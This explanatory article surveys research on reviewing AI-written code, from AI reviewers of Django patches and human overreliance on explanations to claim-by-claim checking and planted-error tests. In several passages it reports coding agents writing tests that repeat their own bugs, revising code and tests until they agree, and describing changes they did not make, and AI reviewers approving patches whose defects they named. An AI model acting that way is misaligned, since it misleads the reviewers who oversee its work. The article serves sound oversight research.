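Many teams now have an AI model review each change, hoping it will catch what a hurried person misses. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites. The models could read the project and run tests. After corrections to the labels, 55 patches counted as wrong, and all but a few of these had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. The researchers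 varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Accepted wrong patches, low → high effort | Rejected correct patches, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% → 45% | 2 of 35 → 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% → 49% | 2 of 35 → 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% → 51% | 2 of 35 → 4 of 35 |

At high effort, Opus accepted 94% of the correct patches and 45% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.1. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests, about 9% of the patches Opus accepted would be wrong, compared with 17% without review.

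The models may be better than these rates suggest. An AI model that examined the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue did not require what the stricter test checks. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. The results also call for caution because Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, ran the statistical analysis and drafted the paper, although the human authors reviewed both. In addition, two of the three authors are connected with Trust My Bot, software that uses an AI review gate of this kind. The researchers also corrected 11 labels after collecting the reviews, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

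A second AI reviewer adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their verdicts had been independent, they would have had about 14 rejections in common, and at least one of them would have rejected about 42 patches. They actually had 22 in common, and at least one of them rejected 34. Some of the overlap is probably there because some faults are easier to find or some labels are doubtful, but a team still gains less from the second reviewer.

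Shared training data could be another cause. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced two thirds of the lines in Django's official fixes that didn't appear in that text. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it recalled fully and 27% for other issues. It may accept a patch because the patch resembles a fix it remembers, and an author model trained on the same code could make the same mistake. But the issues it remembers may also be harder to review.

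### Whether a claim can mislead an AI reviewer

Shen and colleagues hid the coding agent's messages, so their reviewers never had to resist a persuasive description. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how AI reviewers respond to claims about code. The models judged whether C and C++ functions contained a security flaw, using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were false assurances, which stated that the code made a check it did not make, and others were false alarms, which stated that an existing check was missing.

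Models missed more real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. For four of seven models tested later, the drop was 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes increased it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

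An alarm probably gives the model something to look for, and when it looks, it finds the check, whereas an assurance suggests that nothing is left to do. When Liu and Gao asked the same model directly whether each claim was true, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could recognise most of the false assurances but usually didn't check them during the review. The sentence on n = 0 is this kind of assurance, so an AI reviewer that reads the description may be as likely as a person to skip the test.

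Liu and Gao also tried commit-first review on the model, having it judge the code before seeing the notes. This made true notes more useful but did little against false assurances. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to choose that instruction. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and not significant. Checking each claim in a separate request and showing the reviewing model the refuted claims worked better, raising accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. This suggests giving an AI reviewer the code without the description, or having a separate call check the description's claims first.

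### The reviewer's own rationale

An AI reviewer also writes a rationale, which a person then has to judge. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short programming tasks. The models had no tests to run and received one of three instructions: give a verdict, give a verdict and explain it, or do both and propose a fix if the code was wrong. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 74% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 88% when it had to propose fixes as well. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4% to zero.

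The other models did not all follow this pattern. Explaining made little difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on two of the three sets of tasks, it made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs and accept more buggy ones. All five models are now old, and the few false rejections in Shen and colleagues' study suggest that newer models with access to tests do much better. The risk is still worth measuring whenever a team changes its review instructions, because asking for reasons can lead a reviewer to look for faults.

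Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o usually rejected a program while describing it as correct, and Gemini usually approved a program while describing a defect. GPT-4o also did the labelling, so the exact counts are uncertain. In the Django study, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch named the defect in their feedback. The models may have noticed the problem and decided that it was outside the scope of the issue. A team that acts only on the verdict would have no chance to disagree with that judgement.

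Jin and Chen also report that when models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations often misidentified the type of bug. GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in at least 95% of these cases but matched the bug's type in only 58% to 71%. The mismatch rate may overstate how often the explanations would mislead a programmer. In the paper's example, a loop should stop when a number reaches 0 but stops at 12. The explanation identifies the faulty condition and gives the correct one, so a programmer could easily fix the bug from it. It still counts as a mismatch because it describes the problem as "missing logic" instead of a wrong value.

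An AI reviewer's specific objections therefore seem more useful to a person than its approval. In the Django study, 216 of the 232 rejections included an input and its result, or a command and its output, which a person can reproduce. The human reviewer should still look at the code before opening the AI's review, as Tufano and colleagues recommend. The reviewer should also read the feedback in an approval, in case it describes a fault that the model let through.

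## Checking a rationale's claims against evidence

A reviewer can test a specific objection or claim, but not a vague one such as "the design is robust." This difference may be why explanations helped people in some experiments and misled them in others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer.

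### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person given just this answer has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws its path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

If people could check an AI's answers perfectly, even a poor AI would help them, because they could accept its right answers and solve the other problems themselves. If the AI is right with probability a and the person alone is right with probability h, together they would be right with probability a + (1 − a)·h. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right half the time would reach 55% accuracy with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and 90% with one that is right 80% of the time. These figures are upper limits because real checks miss things.

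The same type of explanation can help a reader check the AI's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to condemn the film. Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A reason that the AI made up after reaching its answer can still help if the reader can check it.

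Fok and Weld's table of earlier work covers 29 results. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation supported checking, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people who saw the AI's confidence did as well, or nearly as well, without the explanation. This pattern is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so it isn't an independent test of their theory.

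A check can often prove a claim or disprove it, but not both. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but an invalid path doesn't prove that it has none. Conversely, one wrong result proves that a function is faulty, but correct results don't rule out errors on untested inputs.

### Five maze studies

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in five studies with 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong and gave an explanation, the path it showed went through a wall.

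| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340, half from the first study | More overreliance with written directions, about as much as with no explanation |
| How clearly the path showed the AI's mistake | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | No overreliance when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
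| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more for highlighted paths than for written directions, and more in harder mazes |

The comparison between highlighted paths and written directions is the most relevant to code review. Both contained the same information, but people had to trace the written directions through the maze themselves. A change description that explains how data passes through five functions may be just as hard to use, even if it includes every step.

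A highlighted path may help in medium-sized mazes as well as in the largest ones. Its estimated benefit in medium-sized mazes was about half as large, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a substantial one. The result for the path that changed colour comes from only 15 people, and the colour more or less showed them where the AI had gone wrong.

In the mazes, all the explanations for wrong answers contained a visible flaw. A false description of a code change has no such flaw, and the sentence on n = 0 looks the same whether it is true or false. The maze results therefore show what explanations can do when they expose mistakes, but the rationales in most other experiments did not expose them.

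### Cheap checks that people skip

If the effort of checking were the main obstacle, people should catch mistakes that take only seconds to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Simple addition shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

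People accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found that time pressure and incentives changed people's overall performance, but that faulty AI lowered accuracy regardless.

The theory can accommodate this result, because how worthwhile a check seems depends on how likely people think a mistake is. If a check takes time c, could prevent a loss of time L and has, in the reviewer's opinion, a chance q of finding a fault, it seems worthwhile when q·L > c. Suppose a test takes two minutes and a merged bug would waste ten hours. The test is worth running if the chance of finding a bug is above one in 300. The rationale's sentence on n = 0 makes the test easier to think of, but a reviewer who believes that sentence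 may put the chance at one in a thousand, which would make the test seem not worth running.

This extension makes the theory harder to disprove, because any skipped check can be explained by assuming that the person expected to find nothing. To test it, researchers would need to ask people how likely they think a mistake is before they decide whether to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that few studies measure doubt or checking separately. Most record only whether people followed the AI in the end.

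Research on chatbots provides some support for the idea that evidence can reassure people who don't look at it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 users of a browser assistant trusted its answers more because of the citations but felt no need to check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one user took a high confidence label to mean that the AI had already "double-checked" its answer.

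### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with sources that people could check. Their 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions after seeing an AI's answer to each one. Some AI answers came with an explanation, some with links to three real web pages, and some with both.

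| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The ratios are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the increase for wrong answers is only about one and a half standard errors in the raw figures, so the harm is less certain than the benefit. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, nearly three standard errors, but most of that reduction disappeared when people also saw an explanation.

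Explanations also made people less inclined to seek more information. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation. When the AI gave sources, people opened them slightly less often if there was an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

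Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time and gave the AI's wrong answer the other 63%, although the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. People who had links but didn't open them answered correctly 24% of the time. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference.

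Contradictions helped some people notice mistakes. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap. Park and colleagues' readers flagged most contradictory rationales, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors. People who aren't told to do this may often miss a contradiction or fail to connect it with the answer.

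A limited search found no direct replication of this experiment from 2026. The closest study is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 people judged facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, about 70% of which were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation but no article. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published averages.

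| Material for checking | Time per correct judgement | Right-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Explanation | 25 s | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |

People with the explanation accepted far more of the wrong facts, but they were only slightly worse at telling right facts from wrong ones. The explanation mostly made them more willing to accept facts, whether right or wrong. Some of this effect may come from the instructions, which told this group that "a different AI will check the answer". The researchers had actually asked that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong answers.

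The three paragraphs saved time without increasing wrong acceptance, probably because they supplied evidence but no verdict. They may be less suitable for complicated facts. People with the full article were the most accurate on those, though the difference between them and people with the paragraphs wasn't statistically significant. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which people had barely opened the material, so the results don't show how often people would look at it by choice. For a code change, the equivalent evidence would be the relevant lines of code or the output of a command.

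### Checking a description claim by claim

A reviewer can apply these findings by turning a description into a list of claims that could fail:

1. Write each claim on its own line, splitting sentences at "and" and "because". Leave out praise such as "clean", which no observation could refute.
2. Mark each claim as about behaviour (what the code does), scope (what the change affects) or reason (why the code works).
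3. Write down an observation that would refute the claim.
4. Run the check and record the result.

Suppose the pull request for the activity-log function `latest_entries` has this description: "The function returns the latest n entries, oldest first. The function handles n = 0 without a special case, because an empty slice returns an empty list. Only the history page calls it." The reviewer tests these four claims on a log with the entries a, b and c.

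| Claim | Kind | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive n gives the latest n entries, oldest first | Behaviour | n = 2 gives anything except b, c | b, c |
| n = 0 gives an empty list | Behaviour | n = 0 gives any entry | **a, b, c** |
| An empty slice returns an empty list | Reason | The empty slice `entries[3:]` contains an entry | Empty list |
| Only the history page calls the function | Scope | A search of the project finds another call | No other call |

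Only the check with n = 0 finds the bug, and it also refutes the unstated premise that the slice is empty. The claim about empty slices is true, so a reviewer who tested only that claim would be wrongly reassured.

A false claim about behaviour usually means the code needs fixing, and a false claim about scope means there is more to review. A false reason doesn't prove the code is wrong, so the reviewer should correct the description and test the behaviour separately.

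A reviewer who is short on time can reasonably start with claims about behaviour at unusual values, where a false claim could do the most harm. Claims that pass may still be false. The function could fail for another positive n, and a text search can miss a call if the program builds the function's name as it runs. The list covers only what the description mentions, so the reviewer still has to look for what the description leaves out.

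None of the studies described so far tested this whole procedure with human reviewers. In Liu and Gao's experiments, an AI reviewer was more accurate when it checked each claim in a separate request. But people's accuracy didn't improve when Schröppel divided reasoning traces into steps they could check one at a time. Splitting a rationale may therefore help little unless the reviewer also checks each part.

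### Tests written by the same system

Coding agents often supply tests with their code, which seems to save the reviewer this work. But if the same misunderstanding shaped both, the tests may pass because they repeat the mistake. An agent that believes its function handles n = 0 may see no need to test that case, or may write this test:

```python
assert latest_entries(entries, 0) == entries[-0:]
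```

The test passes because it calculates the expected result with the same faulty slice as the code. An agent can also revise its code and tests until they agree, without either matching what the user asked for.

The value of a passing test depends on how often it would fail if the code were wrong. In an invented example, 80 of 100 changes are correct and pass every test. If independently written tests catch 16 of the 20 faulty changes, 4 get through, and about 5% of the passing changes are faulty. If the agent's own tests catch only 6 because they share mistakes with its code, 14 get through, and about 15% of the passing changes are faulty.

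Having another model write the tests may help, especially if it is given the request and not the code. The two models may still share some blind spots, as the Claude models in Shen and colleagues' study seemed to. A reviewer can get more independent evidence by working out a few expected results from the request before opening the agent's tests. For the log function, "return the latest n entries" implies that n = 0 should return none.

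It also helps to check that a test can fail. The tests with n = 1 and n = 5 pass whether or not the slice is corrected, so they provide no evidence about this bug.

### What a security prompt added and a checklist did not

Reviewers also need to notice problems that no description mentions. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether a prompt or a checklist would help. In their online experiment, 150 developers reviewed the same 160-line Java change, which contained two security flaws. The change wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

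One group received no special instructions. The other three received a prompt to focus on security, and two of these also had a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items. The tailored checklist had seven, all relevant to the change, including items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
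| Security prompt | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Prompt and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Prompt and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Developers with a prompt found the MD5 flaw about three times as often as those without one. The increase was larger for the password in the log, but only one developer without a prompt found it, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Braz and colleagues report that a prompt made the odds of finding a flaw eight times higher, which they describe as making developers eight times more likely to find one. The increase in likelihood is smaller than the increase in odds.

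Neither checklist significantly improved on the prompt alone, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the MD5 flaw, the 95% confidence interval for the tailored checklist runs from less than half to about four times the odds of finding it. Earlier checklist experiments reviewed by Braz and colleagues also had mixed results.

The developers' comments suggest that a prompt can redirect a reviewer's attention but can't teach them which methods are out of date. Several developers without a prompt said they had been looking at other matters, such as the code's structure. Most of those who had the prompt and still missed the MD5 flaw blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

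More recent evidence on warnings about AI also favours specific guidance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them find its errors in three tasks. In another study, a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. For code like the log function, "Check what happens at zero and with an empty log" would therefore probably help a reviewer more than "AI-generated code may contain errors".

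A team that adds such prompts should also count false alarms, which the security experiment couldn't measure because everyone reviewed a flawed change.

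## Assembling a review protocol and testing it with planted errors

The steps from the previous sections combine into one protocol for risky changes. In the table, "programmers" marks a step supported by an experiment with programmers, and "other fields" marks a step supported only by evidence from other kinds of work.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the code, with a one-line prompt naming the main risk | Programmers | A security prompt helped developers find two flaws, but hiding the description is untested |
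| 2 | Records a verdict and any doubts | Other fields | Forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice about meals |
| 3 | Opens the rationale | Other fields | Explanations helped medical students correct wrong first answers |
| 4 | Lists the rationale's claims and checks those that matter | Other fields | Paths through mazes and links to sources reduced overreliance |
| 5 | Hears the case against the change | Programmers | A true comment about one bug helped developers find a similar one, but an AI critic that must supply a failing input is untested |
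| 6 | Accepts, rejects or passes the change to someone else | Untested | – |
| 7 | Logs what changed their mind | Untested | – |

If the change fixes a bug, the claims in step 4 include the proposed cause, and the reviewer tests it by reversing only the blamed factor. Each check needs to look for evidence about a particular fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead.

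For step 7, Lumbroso (2026) proposes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* recording with every important decision what would have reversed it. A log entry might read, "First verdict: accept, unsure about n = 0. Final verdict: reject, because n = 0 returned three entries. Would accept if it returned none." A colleague can test that entry without asking the reviewer. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with his own projects but has not tested it experimentally.

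A limited search found no experiment that tested the whole sequence. In the closest published proposal, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that people review security-sensitive code before they see the AI's rationale for it. The article is conceptual and lists the benefit of judging first as a hypothesis.

### Choosing between the full and the lighter version

For a routine change, the reviewer can read the request and the code, run one case that could fail, and only then read the description and check it for claims the code contradicts. This version is also untested.

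One way to choose is to use Ghanem's criteria, which are how much harm a wrong action would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could have influenced the inputs. A simple rule based on these is to use the full version if a mistake could do serious harm, if nobody could quickly undo it, if no independent test covers the behaviour, or if an attacker could have shaped the change.

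The size of the change isn't on the list. The activity-log function is one line long and easy to revert, but it still needs the full version because reverting it wouldn't help a user whose hidden history someone had already seen.

If a team has more risky changes than it can review properly, requiring approval for each will probably produce careless approvals. Ghanem suggests letting reversible changes through within preset limits and auditing a sample afterwards. The team could also fully review a random 1 in 20 of its routine changes to check whether the rule is classifying risky changes as routine.

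### Why plant errors

Counting the bugs that surface later is a poor test of a review procedure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared pull requests at one company and found that authors opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled requests than after others. Most of this gap reflects busier authors rather than lenient review, since the same authors also opened a request for a new feature 4.8 points more often. The remaining difference of about half a point or less could easily be chance. The researchers also couldn't link a fix to the earlier change, because they didn't know which files each fix touched.

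Planted errors avoid this problem because the team knows in advance which changes are faulty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for companies whose AI agents do much of the research and coding. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

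Records of real defects are still useful alongside the test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends noting whether each defect was found during review, after review, or in production.

### What to plant

To learn whether rationales mislead reviewers, the team needs the same faulty change with and without a plausible false reason, and a correct counterpart of each. For the log function, the four versions could be:

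| Code | Description with a rationale | Description without one |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty: `return entries[-n:]` | "Handles n = 0 without a special case, because an empty slice returns an empty list" | "Adds a function for the latest n entries" |
| Correct: `return entries[-n:] if n else []` | "Handles n = 0 separately, because `entries[-0:]` would return the whole list" | "Adds a function for the latest n entries" |

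Each reviewer should see only one of the four versions. The difference in catch rate between the two faulty versions measures how much the false rationale misleads people. The correct versions prevent reviewers from scoring well by rejecting everything, which would catch every error but also raise a false alarm on every correct change.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the best system may have caught more only because it flagged more problems overall. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. This suggests that the planted errors should include some changes that leave out something the request asked for.

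The planted errors should also vary in how much a reviewer must know to spot them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. For mistakes that required knowledge of the specific business or system, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. A test with only textbook mistakes could therefore make a weak review process look excellent. The slice in the log function is fairly close to a textbook mistake.

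The planted false descriptions should also vary. Some should claim a change the agent didn't make, which was the most common problem in the mismatched pull requests that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand.

### What to report

In an invented example, a team tests its ordinary review with 170 planted errors and 170 correct changes, and tests the full protocol with another 170 of each.

| Measure | Ordinary review | Full protocol |
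|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 85 of 170 (50%) | 111 of 170 (65%) |
| False alarms | 17 of 170 (10%) | 22 of 170 (13%) |
| Minutes per review | 22 | 31 |
| Errors first caught, then accepted | Not recorded | 8 of 105 (8%) |

The last row counts judgements changed for the worse. Reviewers in the protocol group first rejected 105 of the faulty changes. After reading and checking the rationale, they wrongly accepted 8 of these but caught 14 that they had missed, bringing the total rejected to 111. The denominator is 105 because, as with Goddard's prescriptions, it includes only the judgements that could get worse. The team should use the same method to count correct changes that reviewers first accepted and then rejected.

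The protocol's nine extra minutes per change are worthwhile only if enough real changes are faulty. Suppose again that a merged bug loses ten hours and a needless rejection loses one. Over 1,000 changes, the protocol takes an extra 150 hours. If 20% of the changes are faulty, it catches 30 more bugs, saving 300 hours, and adds 24 needless rejections, so it saves about 126 hours overall. If only 2% are faulty, it catches 3 more bugs and adds 29 needless rejections, so it loses about 149 hours overall. With these figures, the protocol saves time when more than about 12% of changes are faulty, or at a lower share if a bug loses more than ten hours. The loss when few changes are faulty is the main argument for a lighter version.

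The 3-point rise in false alarms could easily be due to chance. Confirming a rise that small would take well over 1,000 correct changes in each group, so the team should treat the 12% as a rough guide.

### How many errors a test needs

For a comparison of two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant gives 80% power at the 5% level, which means the test will detect a real difference of that size four times in five and, when there is no difference, will wrongly report one 5% of the time. For 50% and 65%, the formula gives 167, and a slightly more exact version gives 170.

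| Catch rates to tell apart | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 |

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent. If each reviewer sees several planted errors, careful reviewers will catch more of them than hurried ones, so each additional judgement from the same person adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where m is the number of errors per reviewer and r is the correlation between one person's results. With eight errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 290 planted errors and 37 reviewers. Having every reviewer work under both procedures reduces these numbers, but people may carry habits from one procedure to the other.

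Most published experiments are much smaller. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with four experiments, which had 28, 37, 47 and 385 participants. Only the largest could have supplied 170 independent judgements of faulty code per group. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgements of wrong answers for each display, enough to detect a difference of about 20 points. Kaufman and colleagues had about 86 judgements of incorrect assertions per comment condition, if the judgements were spread evenly over the five conditions. Braz and colleagues had 33 to 41 developers per group, which was enough only because the security prompt had a large effect.

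To learn whether the protocol reduces the harm done by false rationales, a team must compare two differences, which takes about four times as many planted errors as measuring one. Detecting a 15-point reduction would take about 340 errors in each of four groups, or 1,360 altogether.

With the invented review times, even the simpler test would take about 300 hours of reviewing, for 340 planted errors and 340 correct changes. A team of 20 that reviews 200 changes a week and plants an error in one of every 50 would need 85 weeks to plant all 340. Smaller teams could pool their results or look only for large effects. They could also use 100 planted errors to measure their current catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

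### What airport screening shows about rare errors

Some industries already test their checkers this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images its officers are screening. Clinical laboratories in the US must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

Airports have a particular reason to do this because people often miss things they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more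 willing to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell whether a target was present didn't clearly change. The analysis shows signs of publication bias, so the average shift may be smaller than reported.

Code reviewers might likewise accept changes more readily as agents improve and faults become rarer. An AI reviewer showed a related tendency in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where a Claude model that could look up figures in company accounts checked more of them when told that errors were more common. Neither result comes from people reading code, and faults are not yet rare enough to cause this problem for a team whose agent gets one change in five wrong.

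Planted targets can help people find rare real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with real targets in 10% of trials. Adding planted targets, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real ones without increasing false alarms. In a version with eye tracking, the share of real targets they found rose from 68% to 76%.

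When students searched for both T and O, planting only one kind of target didn't make them better at finding the other. A team that plants only faulty slices may therefore train its reviewers to look only for faulty slices.

Planted targets were also frequent. In the first experiment, they raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting an error in only one change out of 50 might measure reviewers' catch rate without improving it.

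Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

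Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they received feedback after every trial, probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. The planted trials in Becker and colleagues' experiments appear to have worked by making targets seem more common. A team might therefore do better to tell reviewers about each planted error soon after they decide, without also telling them each time they were right to accept a change.

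### The hazards of planting errors

The worst outcome is that a planted error reaches users. An accepted change may be one click away from release, so the merge system should block planted changes whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review should keep a list of the planted changes, and the team should delete each one after the reviewer's decision so that nobody builds on it.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted changes, for instance because they all come from one account or have no earlier discussion attached. Airports have a similar problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the system. A team can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which changes they think were planted. If they guess much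 better than chance, the catch rate probably overstates how well they catch real errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and replacing them regularly.

Reviewers should know that the programme exists, even if they can't tell which changes belong to it. Knowing about it may make them more careful, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests therefore probably overstate how well reviewers detect errors in ordinary work. The problem is worse for an occasional test than for a permanent programme, in which the extra care becomes part of normal review.

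Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, even if nobody recognises them as planted. To measure this, Ghanem defines a ratio of the reviewers' miss rate on the agent's own faults to their miss rate on faults from an independent source. If reviewers miss 35% of planted errors but a thorough second review shows that they missed 52% of the agent's own, the ratio is about 1.5, and the planted errors have made review look better than it is. The team can make its test more realistic by reusing faults that agents have made. However, faults that escaped an earlier review are probably harder to find than average, so a test with only those would make review look worse than it is.

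Planted errors are better for judging a procedure than for judging a person. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Becker and colleagues report that airport screening officers whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. A software team that copied this with so few errors would mostly be punishing reviewers for bad luck, and would give them a reason to reject anything doubtful.

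### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as of 27 July 2026). Providers must also help overseers stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output.

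For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and some uses in the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that fall under the product laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

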